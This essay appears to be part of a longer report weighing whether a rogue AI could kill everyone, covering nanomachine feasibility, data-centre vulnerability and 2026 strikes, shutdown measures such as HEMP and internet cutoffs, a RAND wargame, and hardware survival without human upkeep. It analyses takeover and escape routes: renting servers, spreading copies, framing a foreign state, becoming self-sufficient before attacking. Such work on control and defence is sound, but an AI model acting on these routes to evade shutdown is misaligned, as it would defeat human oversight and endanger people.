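Bacteria are the best evidence for Yudkowsky's scenario, because they are microscopic machines that copy themselves, and some of them live on sunlight and air. So at least part of what he describes is certainly possible. But his machines would also have to be made of much harder material than living cells, spread everywhere unnoticed, and kill on schedule. No known organism meets all of these requirements, and nobody has built anything close. The scenario may be physically possible, but treating it as a lower bound seems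 far too confident.

### Does new technology need repeated experiments?

Even if such machines are possible, Yudkowsky's AI would have to get them right with almost no testing. *Contra EY*, a reply to his essay published about a week later, argues that no invention has been developed that way. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production came 23 years after that. Messenger RNA vaccines took 36 years to go from the first laboratory synthesis to mass manufacture. The reply estimates that machines as new as Yudkowsky's would take 30 years or more, however clever the AI, because people would have to carry out its experiments.

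The 30-year figure is weak evidence of how long an AI would take, because inventors spent much of that time short of money or customers, and an AI with a clear goal might avoid many of those delays. But the central point, that calculations contain errors which only experiments reveal, doesn't depend on how long past inventions took.

If an AI designed a machine that depended on ten new parts and couldn't test any of them, it would need to be about 99% sure of each part to have a 90% chance that the machine would work. If each part had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten worked would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a 50% chance per part, it would be about 0.1%. If the AI could run tests, a 50% chance per part would be good enough. Each part would take two attempts on average, so developing ten parts one after another would take about 20 rounds, or less than two years at a month per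 round. Real machines would have far more than ten parts, but the AI could test many at the same time.

Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold in reply to doubts about prediction. He recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and then an ordinary AI system did it. *Contra EY* answers that AlphaFold 2 predicted only one stable shape for each protein and couldn't handle the other molecules that proteins work with. That answer is much weaker now, because AlphaFold 3 began predicting many such combinations in 2024.

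AlphaFold 2's developers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had spent decades working out by experiment. An AI can therefore avoid many new experiments by learning from old ones, but only in fields where people have done them. No comparable data exist for the machines Yudkowsky describes, because nobody has ever built one.

The AI might instead simulate the machines from the laws of physics. Exact simulation quickly becomes impossible as molecules get larger, since the calculation required generally grows exponentially with the number of electrons. But engineers seldom need an exact answer, and an AI could choose designs that are easy to predict. In 1945, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima without having tested a complete bomb of that type, because its scientists trusted the simple design. They did test the more complicated type before it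 was used on Nagasaki. The Hiroshima bomb is a good precedent for building something new that works the first time. However, the scientists had done years of experiments on the materials and parts, and Yudkowsky's self-copying machines would lack the bomb's simplicity.

Recent laboratory work suggests that experiments remain necessary but are getting faster. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by the American company Ginkgo Bioworks. The project cut the cost of making a common test protein from $698 to $422 per gram. This took more than 36,000 experiments in six rounds over six months, and people chose the goal and improved some of the ingredients. If an AI needs that many experiments to make a known process cheaper, it would probably need a great many to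 develop a completely new kind of machine. But these experiments took six months, which is far less than 30 years.

Current AI systems also aren't very good at deciding what to test. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents records from real laboratories up to a decision and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. A one-sentence hint often helped, so the agents had knowledge they weren't using, and a small improvement in judgement could raise their scores a lot.

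Even with perfect judgement, an AI would have to wait for experimental results. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can check an answer immediately at almost no cost. In biomedicine each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". Cells take time to grow no matter how fast the AI thinks. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz that she doesn't expect laboratory experiments ever to become unnecessary, though she acknowledged that scientists disagree about this.

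The need for experiments probably rules out Yudkowsky's scenario in its fastest form, in which an AI goes from a design to worldwide extinction with no warning. It doesn't rule out a slower version, in which the AI spends years on experiments that look like ordinary research, though each experiment would give someone another chance to ask what it was for. Nuclear war wouldn't require such experiments, because governments tested the weapons long ago. *Contra EY* accepts that an AI could try to trick people into launching them, but points out that people could start such a war without AI.

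## Can the computers that an AI runs on be destroyed?

An AI that tried to start a war or a pandemic would do its planning in data centres, which are large, hot and easy to find. These buildings, with their power supplies and cables, are the closest thing it would have to a body. Armies have recently shown that they can wreck such buildings. Whether wrecking them would stop an AI depends on where else it could run.

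### The size and weak points of the largest sites

In early 2025 the largest known AI supercomputer was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee. "Trends in AI Supercomputers", a catalogue published that year by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, lists it at 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts, about as much power as 250,000 households use. Companies have built larger ones since. About three quarters of the computing power in the catalogue was in the United States and 15% was in China. The catalogue covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, but if it is roughly representative, the US government has legal authority over most of the places where a very large AI could run.

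A data centre can't be hidden or moved. As Mint's *Decoded* points out, damage to the power distribution or the cooling can stop a site even if every server is intact. Accelerators turn almost all their electricity into heat and have to shut down when that heat isn't removed.

Operators have mostly protected data centres against burglars and breakdowns. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Scientific American that most of the industry's security standards are about who can get into the building, which doesn't help against a drone. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, suggested putting protective screens around generators and ventilation equipment. Shooting drones down is harder because aviation law usually forbids companies from doing it without permission.

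Cables are another weak point. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, according to the research company TeleGeography, cited in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). But more than 600 undersea cables are in service or planned, and traffic can take other routes. Cutting every cable to one data centre is much easier. An AI inside it would keep running, but it couldn't send commands to anything outside.

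### Strikes on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. The explosions damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage, according to Fortune (2026). The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

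AWS divides each of its regions into separate zones so that if one has a fire or a power cut, the others can take over. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that strikes took out two of AWS's three zones in the UAE at once, which was more than standard recovery plans could handle.

AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the repair time. It first expected to restore connections within several hours, then said recovery would take at least a day, according to 404 Media. By the end of April, the estimate was several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. AWS's Bahrain region went completely offline that month after losing a second zone. Cruise missiles later hit the site there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

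Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS concluded in September that it could not recover any data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. The strikes had put buildings out of service for more than six months, but by then most customers had moved their operations to other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach.

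The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Kyiv, where a Russian attack on 23 September destroyed a data centre belonging to the web-hosting company MiroHost. Only about one in 20 of its customers suffered any disruption, according to Scientific American. MiroHost had reserved spare computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia in case of an attack. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reports that on 19 October a Russian ballistic missile damaged a data centre of the telecoms company Datagroup so badly that the company said it could not restore operations there.

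Ukraine attacked three data centres belonging to Yandex, often described as Russia's Google. The one at Kaluga was the largest in Russia, at 63 megawatts. The attack there, Ukraine's second in two days, knocked several parts of the campus offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Email, payments and navigation failed for many users. Mint reported that the three sites also housed Yandex supercomputers with Nvidia A100 accelerators. This makes the strikes the closest case so far to an attack on an AI's hardware.

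Oleg Shakirov, who researches cyber policy, told the Armenian news site Mitk that outsiders didn't really know how bad the damage was, but that two of the sites were still switched off. He expected Yandex to have trouble replacing the equipment, because Russia has to import most of it despite sanctions and high demand worldwide. Yandex could copy its data to another building, but it would still have to replace any accelerators that were destroyed.

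### Storing a model and running it

Model weights are data, so a copy in another country would survive a strike, just as the AWS customers' backups did. A terabyte of weights could sit on a drive in somebody's desk for years. But a stored model doesn't do anything until someone or something loads it onto suitable chips, which are much harder to get than a drive.

Take a one-terabyte model and chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, as Nvidia's H200 has. The weights alone need

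1,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 7.1

chips, so in practice eight. That leaves 128 gigabytes for whatever the model is working on. A server with eight of these chips weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to about 10 kilowatts, roughly the same as a powerful electric shower. Many office buildings could house one without anybody outside noticing.

Running 10,000 copies this way takes 80,000 chips and about 100 megawatts, before counting the cooling. Yandex's entire Kaluga site could power only about 6,000 such servers. A facility that large needs its own substation and cooling plant, which satellites can photograph and an air force can hit. Destroying large data centres could therefore sharply reduce how much an AI does at once, but would be very unlikely to eliminate every copy.

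Counting copies somewhat understates what the hardware can do, because one server can handle dozens of conversations at once with a single set of weights. A few surviving servers could therefore send a lot of emails.

#### Would stolen or rented computers be enough?

A runaway AI might be weak because it would have to run on whatever computing power it could steal or rent. Vermeer argues that a rogue AI might have to gather resources from many different devices, against their owners' defences, while the people fighting it could use whole data centres.

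Most of the world's computers would be of little use to a hostile AI. A laptop can't hold a terabyte of weights in memory, and splitting a model between distant machines makes it slow, because it has to finish each word before starting the next. Suppose eight machines each hold an eighth of the model, and a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel from one to the next. Each word, or part of a word, then takes at least 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 seconds, so an answer of 400 such pieces takes at least 160 seconds. A properly equipped server would usually produce it in well under 30 seconds. The delay would be tolerable for planning a burglary, but a serious handicap in a fast-moving fight over a computer network.

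Renting proper servers would avoid the delay. If a chip costs $3 an hour, a server with eight chips costs about $210,000 a year, so the $10 million that could pay 200 human helpers would rent about 47 servers. If each ran dozens of tasks at once, together they could do the work of a thousand or more people at keyboards. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes examined this possibility for METR in 2024 and found no decisive barrier to rogue systems growing to a large scale.

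However, the owner of rented computers can switch them off. The AI would have to keep paying its bills, and the owner would have to remain unaware of what it was doing. Governments could also order every cloud company to check its largest customers, though small customers would be harder to sort through.

The objection seems right about lasting control but wrong about damage. An AI with 47 servers would be badly outnumbered in a long contest with governments and companies that had millions of accelerators, but it could still plan an attack on a water company or keep a hundred couriers busy. The balance would shift if a very capable model needed only a small amount of computing power. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less hardware, so eight chips will probably run a better model next year than they do now.

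The objection also assumes that the AI can no longer run on its owners' computers. An AI that its owners still trusted would not need to steal any. According to Vox, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres at the companies' expense. The owners could switch such a model off much faster than an air force could destroy the data centres, but they would first have to decide that their main product was dangerous enough to justify it.

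### Electromagnetic pulses

Vermeer considers what could be done if that decision came too late. He imagines a rogue AI that has spread around the world, threatens people on a huge scale and can keep running without human maintenance. He examines three measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone: nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown and software that attacks the AI. He left out bombing data centres and power plants because a quick first look suggested such strikes would be hard to carry out worldwide.

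A nuclear explosion high above the ground causes a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, or HEMP. Radiation from the bomb knocks electrons off air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them send a burst of radio energy towards the ground. In July 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

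The field on the ground can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, a piece of metal one centimetre long picks up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

which can permanently damage small electronic parts connected to it. Longer wires pick up more, so equipment attached to long cables is in greater danger.

A windowless building with metal siding, similar to many large data centres, cuts the field to a tenth, so the same centimetre of metal would pick up about 50 volts. Modern electronics often have some protection against static shocks, which would also help against a pulse. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much a HEMP attack would damage real equipment without carrying one out.

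One explosion covers much less ground than people tend to imagine. The pulse can reach more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so blanketing it at that strength would take

8,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80 explosions

which is within Vermeer's range of roughly 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. There would also have to be gaps between the explosions, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the pulse, and nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be.

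The attack might work better against power lines, which are very long wires. Cutting off the electricity would eventually stop most data centres, but it would also stop hospitals, water pumps and the computers that people needed to fight the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the attack might leave it better off than its opponents. The attack would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might well respond in kind.

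Vermeer points out that if the targets are few and known, authorities could simply cut the power to a group of data centres or a region. A HEMP attack would therefore make sense only against an AI that had spread too widely for that, but this is also the kind of AI it would be least likely to destroy completely. It is hard to think of a realistic case in which such an attack would be the best choice.

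### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop an AI from spreading further and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it, each of which would be difficult because engineers designed the internet to survive the loss of its parts.

Large networks constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of the companies that run these networks are probably outside the United States, and the US government would need control of nearly all of them at the same moment. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

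The domain name system looks easier to reach. It translates memorable names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers shut down, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies expired. But an AI doesn't need memorable names and could keep using the numerical addresses, so the shutdown would probably hurt people more than the AI.

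Physically disconnecting the network would be more robust, but there are more than 1,000 exchanges where networks meet, along with private cables and satellites. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. The remaining network would be slower but still usable.

None of these methods would remove the AI from machines it was already on. People would have to do that separately, while coordinating without the internet. A slower internet would hinder an AI trying to move large files or direct distant machines minute by minute, but it would make little difference to copies that already had their instructions.

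### Software that hunts the AI

The third measure is to fight the AI with other software. One version, which Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power so that the rogue AI couldn't use it. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would look for the rogue AI and delete it.

Both would have to break into computers about as well as the rogue AI did, and both might be hard to remove afterwards. If the hunter's makers restrict it enough to keep it under control, it may lose to an unrestricted opponent, and if they don't, they may end up with two rogue AIs. The hunter's main advantage is that it could use whole data centres legally. Vermeer considers software relatively more likely to work than the other measures, but still highly speculative.

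He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably against an AI that had already spread worldwide, so governments should prevent that situation and plan with other countries in advance. This seems right for the scenario he chose, in which the worldwide AI can look after itself and the United States acts alone at short notice. That scenario is close to the worst one possible. His paper doesn't show that people would be helpless against an AI in a few known buildings, where the most capable models run today.

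### Would people know what to switch off?

Even a good off switch is useless if nobody knows that an AI is behind the trouble. In 2025 RAND tested how officials might handle this, using a scenario called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, with 11 to 14 participants in each. The participants included current and former senior American officials, who played members of the president's National Security Council.

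The scenario began with a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. The players didn't know who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They could hardly do both, so wrongly blaming China in the first week might have turned their most useful ally into an enemy.

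The players found some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down selectively. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since an intruder might disable a switch that existed only in software. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the scenario.

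We can learn little from that last judgement about how far a real AI could spread, because the designers had written the spread into the story. The finding about blame is more useful, because it came up in all four runs and doesn't depend on the AI being especially powerful. The players suspected China without any encouragement from the attacker, so an AI wouldn't have to frame anyone. If it did try to look like a foreign government, the confusion could last much longer than a week.

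### Proposals to strike first

Some people think governments should be ready to attack data centres before a dangerous AI exists. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that governments should shut down all large clusters of GPUs and agree on a limit to the computing power used to train a model. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought this was worth some risk of nuclear war because he expected superintelligent AI to kill everyone. He has since stressed that he meant governments enforcing a treaty, not attacks by individuals.

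In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that major powers would sabotage a rival's AI project if the AI could dominate the world or the rival might lose control of it. The sabotage would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and move on to physical strikes on data centres if those failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat alone would deter states from building such an AI.

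Both proposals have a physical advantage over Vermeer's measures. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips for weeks or months, usually at one site or a few. Until training is finished, there is no complete model to copy. A strike during training would hit the project when it is most concentrated, although the developer could resume if it had saved partly trained weights elsewhere and found enough chips.

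Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centre could start the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. None of the attacks of 2026 led to nuclear war, but they are only weak evidence against this risk, because the countries involved were already fighting, and Ukraine, the UAE and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons. A peacetime American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would be far more dangerous.

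It would also be hard to know when to act. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in 2025, in "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work", that AI progress is much less visible than a missile launch and has no clear line that everyone would recognise. A government might wait for proof until it was too late, or act on suspicion and bomb a weather-forecasting centre by mistake. Rivals could respond to the threat by putting their computers underground, as officials in the UAE are considering because of the Iranian attacks.

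Many data centres also serve civilians. Kubo Mačák, an expert in the laws of war, told Mitk that a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Running military AI tools might be enough to make it a lawful target. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute thought the strikes on Yandex probably broke humanitarian law. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building AI data centres far from cities, which would protect city residents but not the hospitals and banks that use the same computers.

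These objections are stronger against the sabotage doctrine than against Yudkowsky's treaty. Under a treaty, countries would have agreed beforehand what counted as a violation, and inspectors could look inside a building before anyone bombed it. However, the United States and China would both have to agree to such a treaty, and neither has come close. The treaty would also have to become stricter as training became more efficient. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to have more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight GPUs fit in a single server, which customs officers and inspectors would have to find because an air force could not identify it from above.

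## How long would AI computers run without human upkeep?

Inspectors wouldn't have to find a hidden server if it soon broke down by itself. Bill Nye's question about who shovels the coal applies to a single server as much as to a data centre, because people provide the electricity, cooling and spare parts that both need. Whether an AI could meet RAND's fourth requirement for extinction depends on how long it could run without people.

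### The first hours and days

If everyone stopped work at the same moment and the AI had made no preparations, the electricity grid would probably fail first. The grid stores very little energy, so power stations have to produce as much as customers use from one second to the next. Automatic controls correct small mismatches, but people often have to deal with the big ones.

During the Texas freeze of February 2021, the grid's frequency dropped so low that after nine minutes at that level, power stations would have started disconnecting to protect themselves. Operators brought the frequency back up by cutting off customers, with four minutes and 37 seconds to spare, according to ERCOT, which runs the grid. An unattended grid might therefore run smoothly until its first serious fault, then collapse within minutes. But software could probably take over much of the operators' work, since most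 of it is watching readings and sending commands.

Software can't deliver fuel to power plants. American coal plants usually keep two to four months of coal on site, according to the US Energy Information Administration, but bulldozer drivers have to push it onto the conveyors, and the bunkers inside a plant hold only about a day's supply. Gas plants, which generate about 40% of American electricity, mostly burn gas as it arrives by pipeline. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, and a dam needs no fuel, but both usually disconnect themselves when the grid around them collapses, and somebody then has to restart them.

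The Straight Dope, an American column that answered readers' questions, guessed that in a zombie apocalypse scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and most of the United States and Canada would be without power within a day. People who think an AI could survive sometimes reply that dams and nuclear plants could run unattended for weeks or months, but neither claim has been tested.

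When the grid fails, batteries keep a data centre running for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute's design standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for one to three days. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site, which could run about 10,000 copies of a large model, needs

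100,000 × 0.25 = 25,000 litres an hour

or about 20 tanker loads a day. The engines also need fresh oil and filters every few hundred hours, so even with unlimited fuel, most would be in trouble within a few weeks.

Cooling can fail while the power is still on. In August 2023 a dip in the mains voltage stopped the chillers at a Microsoft data centre near Sydney, and some didn't restart by themselves. The three people on the night shift couldn't get round the site quickly enough to restart them by hand. The building overheated, and Microsoft had to turn off servers. It then increased the night shift to seven people. With nobody on site, a fault like this could stop a data centre within an hour or so.

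The network inside a data centre would last much longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month. At that rate, about 97% would still work after five years. Undersea cables might have fewer faults than they do now, because fishing boats and ships' anchors cause most of the damage. However, the shore stations that power them depend on the same grid and diesel. An AI could keep running in one building after losing contact with all the others.

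The times for batteries, generators and cooling are fairly reliable because they come from design standards and real incidents, but the times for the grid as a whole are guesses. Even so, a data centre with no power source of its own except backup generators probably wouldn't run for more than a few days after the grid failed.

An AI that had prepared could run much longer by shutting down most of its copies to save fuel. One eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts and would need 60 litres of diesel a day, so the fuel that runs the 100-megawatt site for one day could in principle run a single server on a small generator for 27 years. The diesel would spoil and the engine would wear out long before then, but months seem possible if something could change the oil. An AI could also choose a site beside a dam, or one with solar panels and batteries. Its running time would then depend more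 on how long the chips lasted.

### How fast chips fail

Nobody publishes a simple death rate for AI chips, but it is possible to estimate one from records of training runs. A common starting point is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta described training a language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Over 54 days, 419 unexpected interruptions stopped the work. Faulty GPUs caused 30.1% of them and faulty GPU memory another 17.2%, which makes about 198 interruptions. Scaled up to a year, this gives

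(198 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.08

or 8% of chips a year. Meta's broader category of GPU problems, at 58.7% of interruptions, gives about 10%. The middle of that range is 9%. If 9% of the surviving chips fail every year, the share left after *t* years is 0.91 to the power *t*:

0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62  
0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39

So about 62% would survive five years and 39% would survive ten.

Meta has published newer figures since. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU parts, mostly memory, caused 214 of the 678 interruptions, or 32%. If each server held eight GPUs, the yearly rate per GPU was

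(2.3 ÷ 1,000) × 365 × 0.32 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on specific faults, and quick removal of misbehaving GPUs, for a fall in one major type of failure. But they also say that a job on 100,000 GPUs suffers a failure every 18 minutes. That comes to about 29,000 failures a year, and if GPU parts caused the same 32%, the yearly rate was about 9% again. The old estimate therefore still looks reasonable for a very large cluster, though a well-run smaller one may do three times better.

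Failure rates in other fleets fall on both sides of 9%. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, which would be 22% a year if each failure had destroyed a different chip. The sample is small, and some failures may have been unrelated to the chips. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer. If those rates are per server, with eight chips in each, they work out at 3% to 7.5% per chip per year.

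All of these calculations probably exaggerate how many chips die, because an interruption often leaves the chip usable. *Leto* (2026) distinguishes failures that need a reset, repair or replacement from those that can be fixed by restarting on the same hardware. Restarts fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre over 855 days. Several kinds of error needed a reset or reboot, and one recovery took 23 hours, but the chip often worked afterwards. The servers were available 99.5% of the time.

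The best long-term evidence comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses the records of 19,319 of its GPUs and finds that 4,220 had one of two serious errors, either of which could lead engineers to replace the chip. That is about 22% in nearly seven years, or roughly 3.5% a year. The true rate may have been higher, because some chips were not in the machine for the whole period. Titan's GPUs were also much older and used less power than today's, so the data are better evidence of how chips age than of how fast a modern one fails.

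| Yearly failure rate | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 74% |
| 9% | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| 22% | 78% | 29% | 8% |

The table assumes a constant failure rate, but chips may fail faster as they wear out. Even in the worst row, more than a quarter of the chips still work after five years. Power usually fails much sooner, and a data centre without its own power source would probably lose power in the first week.

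A large model needs several chips at once, so it could stop working sooner than the table suggests. If 9% of chips fail each year, the chance that all eight chips in a server survive the first year is 0.91⁸, or 47%. After five years it is 2%. Software can spread a model over the working chips in several damaged servers, as long as the network between them still works. The simplest solution, though, is to move working chips from one server to another, which requires a person or a robot.

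### Repairs that need hands

Software already does a large part of data-centre maintenance. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system at Google that diagnoses broken machines. The system cut downtime by 18.3% on GPU machines and 16.1% on machines with Google's own AI chips. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that, in a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, the share of hardware failures that software handled without human help rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July.

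But "handled" here means that the training job recovered. An outside company still had to service the broken machines, and waiting for its visits was the main delay in repairing them. A cluster like this could run without people until it used up its spare machines.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in his newsletter Understanding AI that few if any robots have the agility to repair overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. These jobs are harder for a machine than factory work because the worker has to reach a different place each time and often finds something unexpected there. An AI could hire people to do them as long as there were still people to hire.

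Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* quotes an earlier, more theoretical version of Lee's argument. In it, he argued that robots that could build, fix and supply all the world's machines would be extremely complex, so they would need more robots to service them, and so on in an "infinite regress". He thought evolution had avoided this problem by starting with cells, which copy themselves, and that robots have nothing similar.

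The regress seems avoidable. Robots that could repair their own kind would end it at the first step, provided they had parts, just as doctors can treat one another when they get ill. Lee's examples of practical jobs are much stronger evidence, since nobody has shown robots that can do all of them.

### Would killing everyone be suicide?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used AI's dependence on human upkeep to challenge one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which everybody on Earth falls over dead in the same second. In a world like today's, nobody would be left to run the power stations, make parts or replace chips. AI Impacts therefore concluded that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself.

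AI Impacts argues that even a very capable AI that had worked out how to do all these jobs couldn't be sure of its skills until it had tried them. Engineers learned much of the necessary knowledge through experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. Even robots with perfect hands wouldn't be enough, because most people have the dexterity to repair a turbine but lack the knowledge.

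A hostile AI could practise running its own power grid or making its own chips before acting against people, but people would notice this much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could instead force or persuade experts to work for it until it had learned their skills, but it would need the right experts all over the world, and recruiting them would be harder than winning over one small group.

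An AI might also not care about surviving. AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals has a reason to care, because it can't pursue them once it stops running, while an AI without such goals has less reason to seek power or kill everyone. It accepts that humans sometimes commit murder-suicide and that an AI could too.

The argument works best against a sudden attack by an AI that depends on people and has plans for the distant future. It doesn't cover an AI that kills everyone because it misjudges its own abilities, or one that can achieve its goal before the power goes off. The AI's dependence also doesn't protect people permanently, since an AI that understood the argument would have a reason to become independent before it attacked. A reader of the essay complained that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks partial solutions, such as the AI cutting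 its power use. That seems fair, but those solutions would mostly delay the problem, because the AI would still have to replace its hardware eventually.

### Self-sufficient AI

This protection would run out once AI became what Ajeya Cotra of METR calls self-sufficient. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supplies, robots and industry, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

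To meet the definition, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they ran on, and also expand, which would at some point mean mining raw materials and making new chips. The definition also depends on what people have actually built, so an AI clever enough to run a power station through robots doesn't meet it if humans still run all the power stations. Cotra regards this as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate within a couple of years of being able to.

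She wrote in January 2026 that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would not survive either. But she thinks they could take over and keep control while people still did essential physical work.

Lee disagreed with Cotra's forecast, and Clara Collier interviewed them both for the magazine Asterisk in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra repeated that she thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. His median estimate was 50 years.

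#### Bodies or brains

Lee's pessimism comes from years of writing about robots. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where Starship, a delivery company, was using small wheeled robots to bring people lunch. The robots worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects they needed too much engineering and human upkeep for the small profit they made. Self-driving taxis have followed a similar course. Once someone builds a humanoid robot that can do everything a person can, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more cheap, repairable ones.

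Cotra pointed out that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that these are not very useful. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, she leans towards thinking the problem is their brains rather than their bodies. If she is right, the number of useful robots might soon grow along a predictable curve, as the number of solar panels has.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are bad too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Collier mentioned Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to collect training data for such skills. Collier also mentioned the reply that other kinds of sensor might make up for this, as laser scanners do on self-driving cars.

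Lee is as worried about robots' reliability as he is about their hands. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He gave the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out. No business would buy such a robot, but a self-sufficient AI might still be able to use it. If each robot did 80 hours of work a week and then needed eight hours of another robot's time to fix it, repairs would take up only 10% of the robots' work. Supplying the motors would be a bigger problem, because each robot would use up 52 a year. Lee said that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could manage with robots that broke down weekly, by constantly repairing or replacing them.

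#### How many people would it need?

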